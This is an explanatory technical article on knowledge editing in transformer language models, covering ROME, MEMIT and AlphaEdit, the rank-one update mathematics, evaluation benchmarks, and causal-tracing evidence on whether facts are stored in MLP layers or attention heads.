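# Editing facts in language models at attention heads and at MLP layers

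## How a language model recalls a fact and how an edit changes it

Knowledge editing techniques change single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A fact here consists of a subject (Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an object (Paris). An edit replaces the object. If the new object is Rome, the edited model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", give the same answer when a user words the question differently, and still place the Louvre in Paris.

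Researchers want to edit facts in language models because facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to fix a few of them costs far too much. They also want to learn where a model stores facts. If rewriting one matrix makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that matrix may be where the model stored the tower's location. This inference is uncertain, because rewriting either the MLP layers or the attention heads can produce the same change.

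### From prompt to answer

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the Llama family. They first split the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the two most important tokens are "Tower", the last token of the subject, and "in", the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer.

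Each token starts as a vector and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their outputs to the token's vector, which is called the residual stream. The vector after layer $l$ is $h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$, where $a^l$ is the attention output and $m^l$ is the MLP output. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so several layers can each contribute part of a fact.

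The MLP, which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN), processes each token's vector separately. Its first matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function damps some of the entries, and its second matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Most editing methods change this second matrix, called the MLP output matrix.

Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention head controls which tokens it reads from and what it writes, and an editor can change these separately. The head weights the tokens it reads by comparing a query vector, computed from the current token, with key vectors computed from each token up to and including the current one. It then computes a value vector from each of those tokens, takes the weighted sum of the values, and passes the result through an output matrix into the current token's residual stream.

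Heads read only backwards. When the model computes its vector for "Tower" it has no access to "is located in", so whatever it adds there has to serve any question about the tower, whether about its city, its height or its engineer. (In "The capital of Malaysia is" the relation comes first, and this no longer holds.)

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this output step to the residual stream at a middle layer, or to the output of a single head or MLP, and shows which tokens score highest. Applied at "in" layer by layer, it can show roughly where Paris starts to score higher than every other token, and in an edited model, where Rome does. The results are rough because training fitted the output matrix to vectors from the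 last layer, so a middle layer may carry information that the lens doesn't show. A high score for Paris also does not establish that later layers use that information.

### The three-step account of recall

According to the standard account, these parts produce "Paris" as follows. At the last subject token, early and middle MLP layers add attributes of the Eiffel Tower to the vector for "Tower". Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the final token, "in", and its vector comes to represent a request for a location. Then attention heads in the middle and late layers attend from the final token to "Tower" and extract the attribute that fits the request.

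This three-step account is a hypothesis, and earlier versions of it had fewer steps. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output memorized properties of it, and that attention at high layers then copies the sum of these outputs to the final token. It also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. The follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), added a first stage in which early attention gathers the pieces of the subject's name into the last subject token, and it assigned recall in GPT-J to six MLP layers (3 to 8) acting jointly. Later interpretability work added the separate path for the relation, which requires the attention heads to select from the sum instead of copying it.

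On this account, an editor can intervene at two places in a model. The storage site is the early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and the extraction site is the middle and late attention heads at the final token. If the account is right, edits at the two sites should have different effects. Writing Rome at the storage site changes the information that every later head reads from "Tower". Writing it at the extraction site changes how the model selects an answer, but the subject's vector may still contain Paris, which a different question could elicit.

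### Writing the new fact

Most editing methods use an approach called locate-then-edit. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit's location as a layer and a token. The token is the last token of the subject. Researchers choose the layer either by causal tracing, which restores single activations in a run on corrupted input to see which of them bring the answer back, or by trying every layer and keeping the best.

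Once the address is fixed, the editor finds a target output by keeping all weights unchanged and adjusting the MLP's output vector at "Tower" by gradient descent until the model predicts Rome. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editor that Meng and colleagues built to test their hypothesis, does this with random text in front of the prompt so that the vector works in more than one context. It also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

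Only then do weights change. The vector that enters the MLP output matrix at "Tower" serves as the key, the target output as the value, and the editor solves a least-squares problem for a weight change that makes the matrix return this value for this key while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the keys and values inside attention heads; the shared names are an accident that has confused many readers.)

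The editing procedure does not check whether the chosen matrix stored Paris. Gradient descent searches for any vector that makes the model answer Rome, and that vector need not resemble an ordinary memory. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the unedited model gave the correct object of a fact an average probability of 0.49, while the new objects averaged 0.99 after edits with EMMET, a version of ROME for batches of facts. Over 10,000 edits to the same model, MEMIT, the successor to ROME, also increased the norm of the edited matrices to more than ten times its original value. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layers come to outweigh the rest of the network. If so, the edits can produce the right answer largely without replacing a stored one.

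Three editing methods appear throughout this literature. They differ mainly in how many facts they write and how strongly they protect the model's other facts. ROME changes one layer to write one fact, and it requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly.

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) edits many facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It finds a target vector for each fact at the top layer, then works upwards from the bottom one, giving each layer a share of the remaining change and recomputing the activations before moving to the next. Instead of imposing ROME's exact constraint, it balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits in GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer for 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied 10,000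 times in a row.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter form of protection. It uses 100,000 Wikipedia facts to estimate which input directions the MLP output matrix already uses, then projects the weight change onto the remaining directions (the null space). If these directions were wholly unused, the matrix would return exactly what it did before for all the protected inputs. Few directions are wholly unused, so the method also treats those below a small threshold as free. The protection extends only as far as the Wikipedia sample represents what the model knows. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, where each edit stays in place as later ones are made, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edit success and MEMIT scored 65.7%. AlphaEdit's score on neighbouring facts that should not change still fell to 67.9%, from 89.5% in the unedited model. Edit success also depends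 on the model, since MEMIT scored 98.6% after the same 2,000 edits in GPT-J.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single objective covers ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with one weight on the new facts and another on the old. It yields ROME's exact constraint as the weight on new facts grows without limit, and AlphaEdit's projection as the weight on old facts does. MEMIT lies between these limits. The paper also reports that AlphaEdit and MEMIT both break down after about 2,000 sequential edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while one joint batch of 10,000 edits still works.

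All this happens in MLPs, and four years later most methods still edit there rather than in attention heads. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes mainstream methods as editing the second linear layer of early feed-forward blocks. The same group's new editor, GEDIT, changes that matrix too (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*). Outside that group, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), a study of how to choose the layer, also runs its experiments with ROME and two of its descendants. The debate in these papers is over which MLP layer to edit and how to regularize the change.

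### Tests and scores

Most of the numbers come from two datasets. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of questions and answers. For the question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", an edit changes the answer from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. CounterFact, released with ROME, holds 21,919 deliberately false statements to which the unedited model gives low probability. Each record has one statement to insert, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbours, which are subjects that share the original object. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. It should not change the field of Robert Millikan, who was also a physicist. After the edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL still described Millikan as a physicist. After the edit with MEND, a rival editor that uses a trained network to predict weight changes,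 it described him as a medical scientist who studied the immune system.

The standard scores follow from this layout.

- Edit success asks whether the edited prompt now brings the new object. Papers also write efficacy, reliability or rewrite accuracy.
- Generalization asks the same for paraphrases.
- Specificity, or locality, asks whether answers that the edit should not touch stay as they were.
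- Portability asks whether the edit carries over to related questions. After the Humphrey edit, the city where he lived as a student should be Ann Arbor.

Papers can use the same name for metrics they calculate differently. On CounterFact, ROME's original test counts an edit as successful when the new object is more probable than the old one. An edit that changes Paris to Rome therefore passes if the model gives Rome 2% and Paris 1%, even if it would print something else. Some papers use a stricter test, which requires the new object to be the top prediction. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* scores each token separately and supplies the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing), which gives partial credit for a long answer that the model might never have begun by itself.

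Reported specificity varies even more. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, report 99.6% locality for MEMIT on zsRE with GPT-J, one edit at a time. The MEMIT paper reports 26.6% specificity for the same editor, dataset and model after 10,000 edits. These figures hardly conflict, because Yao and colleagues count answers that the edit left unchanged, whereas the MEMIT paper counts correct answers, and the unedited GPT-J got only 27.0% of those right. Neither figure is a demanding test of specificity, since zsRE draws its unrelated questions from all topics and an edit is most likely to damage facts close to the edited subject. CounterFact is a harder test because it asks about neighbouring subjects.

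Portability has the loosest definition. Yao and colleagues introduced it with three kinds of question, which give the subject another name, reverse the relation, or require one further step of reasoning. *EAMET* (2025) keeps the first and third kinds and adds questions about logical consequences of the edit, while *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term only for one-step reasoning.

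RippleEdits, the third dataset, breaks this territory into parts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, give its size as 5,000 edits, though the three subsets they list add up to 4,000. In their worked example the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, one Nicholas Carminowe. Six criteria then apply:

- Logical generalization: Carminowe's sibling is now Prince.
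- Compositionality I: a question about the profession of Prince's sibling can now have Carminowe's profession as its answer.
- Compositionality II: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling too.
- Subject aliasing: so does Prince Roger Nelson.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still his sister.
- Relation specificity: his mother is still his mother.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% on these criteria when making single edits to models from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). A baseline that changed no weights and only put "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. That model could therefore draw many inferences from a fact in its prompt that it failed to draw when ROME wrote the fact into an MLP matrix.

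The benchmark is still in use, but its scores need careful interpretation because they cover only edits that succeeded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that this left between 18 and 99 of 100 edits, depending on the model and method, so averages for different models and methods cover different facts.

This kind of selection may also explain why two studies disagree about aliases. Yao and colleagues found that ROME in GPT-J, making one edit at a time, gave the new answer for 94.9% of zsRE paraphrases but for only 37.4% of questions that used another name for the subject. Cohen and colleagues report at least 86.8% on subject aliasing in every setting, including ROME in GPT-J. Their protocol drops any test question that the model could not answer before the edit, which probably removes the aliases that the model barely connects with the subject. The lower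 figure fits the recipe better, because the edit depends on a key computed from the subject's name, and the matrix receives a different vector for "the Iron Lady" than for "the Eiffel Tower".

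## What the mathematics allows an edit to do at each site

ROME, MEMIT and related methods finish by solving a small linear algebra problem for the change to one weight matrix. The solution works for any matrix that multiplies a vector, whether in an MLP or an attention layer. Edits at the storage site and at the extraction site therefore differ mainly in the key vector, because the key determines which other prompts the edit also changes.

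### The rank-one update

Let $W$ be the matrix to edit, $k_*$ the key of the new fact and $v_*$ its new value. The columns of $K_0$ are keys whose outputs should stay the same. The edit adds to $W$ the change $\Delta$ that minimizes the disturbance to those outputs, $\|\Delta K_0\|^2$, subject to $(W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$.

Write $r = v_* - Wk_*$ for the difference between the new output and the old one, and $C = K_0K_0^T$ for the (uncentred) covariance of the preserved keys. The disturbance equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^T)$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint $\Delta k_* = r$, the function to minimize is

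$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^T) - \Lambda^T(\Delta k_* - r).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^T$, so $\Delta = \Lambda k_*^TC^{-1}$. Putting this back into the constraint gives $\Lambda = r/(k_*^TC^{-1}k_*)$, and the update is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k_*^TC^{-1}}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}.$$

This is a column times a row, which is why ROME has "rank-one" in its name. Any other input $k$ now receives the extra output

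$$\Delta k = \frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}\;r.$$

Every input gets the same vector $r$, scaled by a single number that measures its overlap with the edited key.

Meng and colleagues derived this update by assuming that pretraining had made $W$ the best least-squares store of its old keys and values. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derive the same formula by requiring only that the old outputs stay unchanged, a condition one can impose on any matrix. A successful rank-one edit is therefore weak evidence that the matrix stored facts before the edit.

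A 2×2 case shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity, and let the edit give the key (1, 0) the new value (0, 1). The old value was (1, 0), so $r$ = (−1, 1), and

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as required. It still sends (0, 1) to itself, because that key is orthogonal to the edited one. The original matrix sent (0.8, 0.6) to itself, but the new one sends it to (0, 1.4). This is a shift of (−0.8, 0.8), or 0.8 times the change at the edited key.

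Suppose the first coordinate of the output counts towards Paris and the second towards Rome. The output for the key (0.8, 0.6) favoured Paris by 0.2 before the edit and favours Rome by 1.4 after it. The formula gives this result whether the key comes from "Tower" after a different opening sentence, in which case the edit has generalized, or from the Arc de Triomphe, in which case the edit has wrongly changed a second monument's location to Rome.

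An editor could protect (0.8, 0.6) by requiring the edited matrix to give it the same output as before. In two dimensions, this requirement and the edit itself determine the whole matrix, and (0, 1), which the simple edit left unchanged, now maps to (1.33, −0.33). Real MLP matrices have thousands of input dimensions, so an editor can protect many more keys, but the same problem returns once the protected keys span the input space.

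The covariance matters when the model uses some directions more than others. Suppose the edited key is (0.8, 0.6) and the preserved keys have four times as much squared activity in the second direction as in the first, so that $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. If $C$ were the identity, the key (1, 0) would receive 0.8 of the change and (0, 1) would receive 0.6. With this $C$, they receive 1.10 and 0.21. The update shifts its side effects from the more heavily used direction to the less used one, which is sensible as long as the Wikipedia text from which Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ is a fair sample.

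### Many facts in one update

MEMIT replaces the exact constraint with a second squared error. If the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and new values of a batch, and $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the editor minimizes

$$\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T) = RK_1^T$, and therefore

$$\Delta = RK_1^T(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

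In the 2×2 case with $\lambda = 1$, this update is half the size of ROME's. The key (1, 0) then returns (0.5, 0.5), a tie between Paris and Rome. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it receives 91% of the change. (In practice Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about 15,000 for MEMIT, but there it multiplies an average over sampled keys, so the number doesn't compare with the one here.)

Exact constraints also work for batches. For EMMET, Gupta and colleagues derive the formula

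$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^TC^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^TC^{-1}.$$

The inner inverse exists only if the keys in the batch are linearly independent. Keys that are independent but nearly parallel make the inverse numerically unstable. Gupta and colleagues add 0.1 to the diagonal to control this instability, which slightly loosens the constraint.

Two facts about the same subject cannot be edited independently. ROME and MEMIT both compute the key from text that ends with the subject's name, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by Brunel" have the same key. A matrix can return only one value for that key, and the least-squares solution returns the average of the two values, shrunk somewhat by $\lambda$. That average can work for both facts only if later layers extract the city from it for one question and the engineer for the other.

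Gupta and colleagues also compared the formulas without MEMIT's usual spreading of each edit over several layers. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits one at a time, each to a single layer, with a stabilized version of ROME and with MEMIT. In GPT-J, the edited model preferred the new object to the old on 97.3% of paraphrases with ROME's formula and 97.1% with MEMIT's. In Llama-2-7B, the figures were 96.7% and 91.7%. MEMIT confined to one layer still handled batches of 256 edits in Llama-2-7B, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, and EMMET performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000. ROME's collapse after 10,000 edits is probably due more to making the edits sequentially than to the exact constraint.

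### The same algebra in an attention layer

An attention layer's output matrix, $W_O$, acts on a single vector $z = (o_1, \ldots, o_H)$, which joins the weighted sums from all the heads end to end. Both derivations therefore apply unchanged, with $z$ as the key and $W_Oz$ as the value. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form in IntAttn-Edit, an editor that changes attention and MLP matrices together.

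The key is now the concatenated outputs of all the heads, so the overlap between two prompts' keys is the sum of the overlaps at each head. Suppose that, on a paraphrase, the heads that account for half of the key's squared length return the same output as on the original prompt, while the others return something unrelated. If $C$ is the identity, the paraphrase receives half of the change. An editor can also restrict the change to one head's columns of $W_O$, in which case the key is that head's output alone.

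An attention layer applies $W_O$ at every token, just as an MLP applies its output matrix, so an editor can choose the component and the token separately. An editor that takes $z$ from "Tower" writes into the subject's vector, where later heads can read it. Such an edit is more like an MLP edit at the storage site than like an edit to the heads that produce the answer at "in".

### What a key can depend on

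The choice of token matters because heads read only from the current token and earlier ones. Before the first layer, the vector at each token depends only on that token and its position. In each layer, attention mixes only the vectors up to the current token, and the MLP works on each vector separately. By induction, the vector at "Tower" depends only on the words up to "Tower" at every depth. "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "The Eiffel Tower can be found in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" therefore all produce exactly the same vectors at "Tower".

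An edit keyed to the last subject token therefore writes the same thing however the user phrases the rest of the question. No benchmark of paraphrases could give as strong a guarantee, but it covers only what the edited layer writes, not whether a head in a later layer reads it.

The same fact limits the edit, which cannot distinguish between these relations and so is also present when the question is about the designer. To change the tower's location to Rome without changing its designer, the editor needs a value that makes location heads output Rome but does not affect designer heads. ROME's penalty on changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" encourages this only indirectly, because the objective has no term for the designer, the height or the year of construction.

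Words before the subject do alter the key. ROME averages the key over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, so in any actual sentence the matrix receives a vector that overlaps with the edited key but doesn't equal it, like (0.8, 0.6) in the small case. If the subject's name doesn't appear before the answer, its key may never arise. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

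At the final token, "in", the vector can by contrast depend on the whole prompt, so a key taken there can contain both the subject and the relation. Such a key can provide the information needed to change the tower's city without changing its designer. The drawback is that the key also depends on the prompt's wording.

Suppose the edited prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and its final-token key has length 1, with the subject accounting for 0.4 of the squared length, the relation for 0.4 and the exact wording for 0.2. Suppose also that unrelated subjects, relations and wordings are orthogonal. If $C$ is the identity, a paraphrase receives 0.8 of the change because it shares the subject and the relation. "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" shares only the subject and receives 0.4. "The Louvre is located in" shares the relation and the wording and receives 0.6, so the edit affects a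 neighbouring subject more than it affects a different question about the edited subject.

This happens because a linear map adds up partial matches. It cannot require that the subject and the relation both match unless some entry of the key is active only for that combination. Earlier layers and the nonlinear function inside an MLP can create such entries, so the real overlaps may be much better than these invented ones.

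Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every layer and token of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and keys from earlier or later tokens gave poor generalization, poor specificity or both. This result agrees with the argument but doesn't test attention heads, because ROME rewrote an MLP in every case.

### Attention weight and content

What a head contributes to the answer depends on how much attention it pays to each token and on what it reads there. Let $u_j$ be the content at token $j$, measured as the amount by which the head would favour Rome over Paris if it attended to that token alone. If $g_j$ is the token's attention score, the head contributes

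$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j,\qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_i e^{g_i}}.$$

For example, a head at the final token might read from two tokens with equal scores, so that each has weight 0.5. The subject token has content −2 and the other token has content 0, where negative values favour Paris and positive values favour Rome. The head therefore contributes −1. If an edit changes the subject token's content to +4 and attention stays fixed, the head contributes +2, which favours Rome.

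Attention can change too, because the head computes its scores from the residual stream that the edit altered. If the subject's score rises by 2, its weight becomes $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88, and the contribution rises to 3.52.

The weights always sum to 1, so the other token's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and it loses about three-quarters of its influence on this head. In the example, that token carried no information about Paris or Rome. If it had carried the word that distinguishes a question about the designer, or a fact supplied in the prompt, the head would now pass much less of that information to the final token. Drawing more attention to "Tower" is one way an editor's target vector can make the model produce Rome. Researchers have measured this kind of attention drift in edited models.

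The split of an edit's effect between attention weight and content can depend on which changes first. In the example, the total gain is 4.52. If the content changes first, it accounts for 3 and the extra attention for 1.52. If the attention changes first, the head puts more weight on content that still favours Paris, so the head's contribution falls by 0.76 and the change of content then accounts for 5.28. Any reported share for attention weights therefore depends on the order chosen, or on the rule used to divide the difference.

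The editor did not change the head's weights in either case. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) found that middle and late attention layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B contributed most of the gain for the new object, even though ROME and MEMIT had changed only MLPs. A large change in a head's output is therefore not evidence that the edit, or the original fact, is located in that head.

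Editing a head directly has a narrower effect. Suppose three heads read the subject as the head above did, each contributing −1, for a total of −3. Rewriting one head's value or output weights so that it contributes +2 brings the total to 0, a tie, because the other two still read Paris from an unchanged subject vector. Changing the content at the subject token changes all three contributions to +2, for a total of +6. For an edit to one head to change the answer, that head has to contribute more than +2, and the model could still answer Paris to a question that draws more heavily on the other heads.

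An MLP edit doesn't remove Paris from the subject vector either, because ROME changes the output of only one matrix. Whatever other MLP layers and the early attention layers wrote about Paris stays in the residual stream. The edit outweighs it in heads that combine everything into one score, but a head that reads a different direction might still detect it.

### Whether attention weights can store facts

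Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a small transformer can store facts in either its attention heads or its MLPs. So the three-step account we have assumed so far, in which MLPs store facts and heads only retrieve them, isn't mathematically necessary.

A single matrix can store associations as a sum of outer products, $W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}e_x^T$, where $e_x$ is the vector for an input token and $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector for the output it should produce. If the input vectors are orthogonal, a matrix of width $d$ can store only $d$ associations. If they are random points on a sphere, it can store close to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, provided that different inputs have different outputs. The stored pairs then interfere with one another, but recall still works if the right output scores highest. An MLP with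 hidden width $m$ can likewise store close to $md$ associations.

When a matrix stores many more associations than it has input dimensions, their keys normally span the whole input space, so no direction is orthogonal to all of them. Editing one association then shifts the outputs for some others. The model tolerates small shifts because an output close to the right one still decodes to the right answer, which is also why the matrix could store so many associations.

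Nichani and colleagues study factual recall with a one-layer transformer and a synthetic task. Each sequence places one subject token and one relation token among noise tokens, and the model must output the matching answer at the end. They construct two solutions to this task.

In the attention-only construction, the product of each head's value and output matrices maps a subject to the sum of all answers that are true of it, and a relation to the sum of all answers that fit it. For France and "capital", Paris appears in both sums and scores 2, while Rome and the French president each appear in one and score 1. In the construction with an MLP, attention only copies the subject and relation vectors to the last token, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer.

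An edit to the attention-only model would subtract Paris from the sum for France and add Rome. The edit would still work if the surrounding noise tokens changed, and it would not change the answer about the president, because Rome isn't the name of a president. These properties are usually credited to MLP edits at the last subject token, but this edit to attention weights also has them because it changes what the head reads from the subject. In the other construction, the MLP stores the fact at the last token, with a key that contains both subject and relation. Neither solution resembles the three-step account. With a single layer, no attention follows the MLP, so nothing the MLP wrote at the subject token could reach the answer.

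The attention-only construction needs roughly as many attention parameters as there are facts. The construction that uses an MLP needs roughly as many MLP parameters as there are facts, plus enough attention to find the subject and the relation among the noise. Nichani and colleagues also trained such models on 1,024 facts (32 subjects and 32 relations). Accuracy stayed near 100% when they shrank the MLP and enlarged the attention layer, or did the opposite, as long as the attention layer stayed above a minimum size.

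The theorems make the strong assumptions that subjects and relations are single tokens with fixed random vectors, that each pair has one answer, and that no two relations share an answer. The attention-only construction needs the last condition. If a person was born in Paris and died in London, and both cities are possible birthplaces, then both score 2 for birthplace and the scores don't identify the right answer. The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, though the trained models suggest that gradient descent can find a comparable solution on this task.

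Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, take up the MLP side and ask what a stored fact needs in order to be usable inside a transformer. Their measure is the decoding margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores its closest rival. For their constructed MLP with $F$ facts, hidden width $m$ and vectors of width $d$, the smallest margin satisfies

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - c\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}},$$

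where $c$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the other term is interference from all the other facts. The margin stays positive as long as the number of parameters grows in proportion to $F\log F$, which is the best possible rate.

The margin needs to be well above zero because attention never delivers the exact key. It mixes in a little of every other token, and the error grew as Garcia and colleagues added more irrelevant tokens to the sequence. When they inserted trained MLPs into a transformer, the MLPs stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin passed zero, but the transformer answered reliably only once that margin was well above zero.

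The same reasoning may help explain why editors give new answers such a large margin. If the new answer only just wins at the edit's own key, it can lose at a key that receives 0.8 of the change, so a large margin makes the edit more robust to different openings. But the change to every other input is a multiple of the same vector $r$, so lengthening $r$ increases the side effects in proportion.

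Garcia and colleagues also tried replacing the old MLP with a new one trained on the revised list of facts. In a one-layer transformer trained on synthetic sentences about books and their authors, with 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of edit success, paraphrases and untouched facts. AlphaEdit, the best of the rival editors, scored 0.550. The comparison favours the swap, since the transformer had learned from the start to use a separate fact-storing MLP and the experimenters had a complete list of the facts it stored, which nobody has for a pretrained model.

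Their main result assumes a single layer, limited attention noise, and key and value vectors spread evenly in all directions. They extend it to unevenly spread vectors, like those in real language models, but this adds factors that reduce the capacity. They haven't shown that MLPs in pretrained models work this way. Nichani and colleagues also leave open to what extent larger models use such memories, and whether one can tell if a given fact is stored in attention or in an MLP.

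## Locating recall in unedited models

A transformer can in principle store facts in attention or in MLPs, so researchers have to experiment on trained models to find out which of the two the models use. The best-known method is causal tracing.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL to choose where ROME should edit. The method runs the model three times for a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

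1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenters save every internal vector and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one vector, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point from the repaired vector.

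The total effect of the noise is $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, and the indirect effect of a vector is $P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$. A large indirect effect means the vector carries enough information about the subject to recover much of the answer's probability.

Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, according to the paper's main text. (The appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

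To find which component produced the useful part of the vector, Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final token, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

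These two peaks are the evidence for the storage site and the extraction site. The early peak is more surprising. The late peak is expected because the model computes its answer from the final token's last vector, so restoring that vector must bring the answer back completely.

Individual prompts vary a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window separately for each prompt, the probability averaged 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Part of that gap comes from picking the maximum of many noisy values, but some facts do depend on a token other than the last one in the subject. The decisive token was in "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player. An editor that always takes its key from the last subject token does not account for these differences.

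### Severing a path

A restored vector can bring back "Seattle" because it already contains the city, or because it identifies the Space Needle and later MLPs supply the city. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the last subject token while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer vectors therefore depend on the middle MLPs to make them usable by later layers. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

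The result for attention is weaker evidence than the result for MLPs. In the restored run, the earlier tokens of the subject's name are still noisy, so attention at the last subject token copies much the same noise from them whether or not the experimenters freeze that attention. The test can therefore hardly detect attention that moves information from the rest of the name to the last token.

Tracing with noise on the subject also misses components that respond only to the relation. Their output is nearly the same in all three runs, so a trace shows no effect from them, however much they contribute to the answer.

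### Blocking what the final token reads

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked when information reaches the final token. They left the prompt intact and stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. (Setting an attention score to minus infinity before the softmax gives that token a weight of zero.)

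Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation thus reaches the final token before the subject's attributes do. Geva and colleagues also found this order in prompts that put the relation first. Information from the blocked tokens may still reach the final token if it moved to other tokens in lower layers.

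They also tested what information the subject's vector contains. They used the logit lens to find the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, the share approached 50%. Removing ten early MLP layers at the last subject token reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

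Next they applied the logit lens to each attention layer's output at the final token. In 68.2% of prompts, the top-scoring token of at least one attention output was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When the subject tokens were blocked, the attention figure fell to 30.2%.

Attention does more here than copy the most prominent attribute. When an attention output decoded to the answer, that answer ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens that the logit lens decoded from the subject's vector. The heads had selected it from many candidates, or at least from a vector in which the logit lens could barely detect it.

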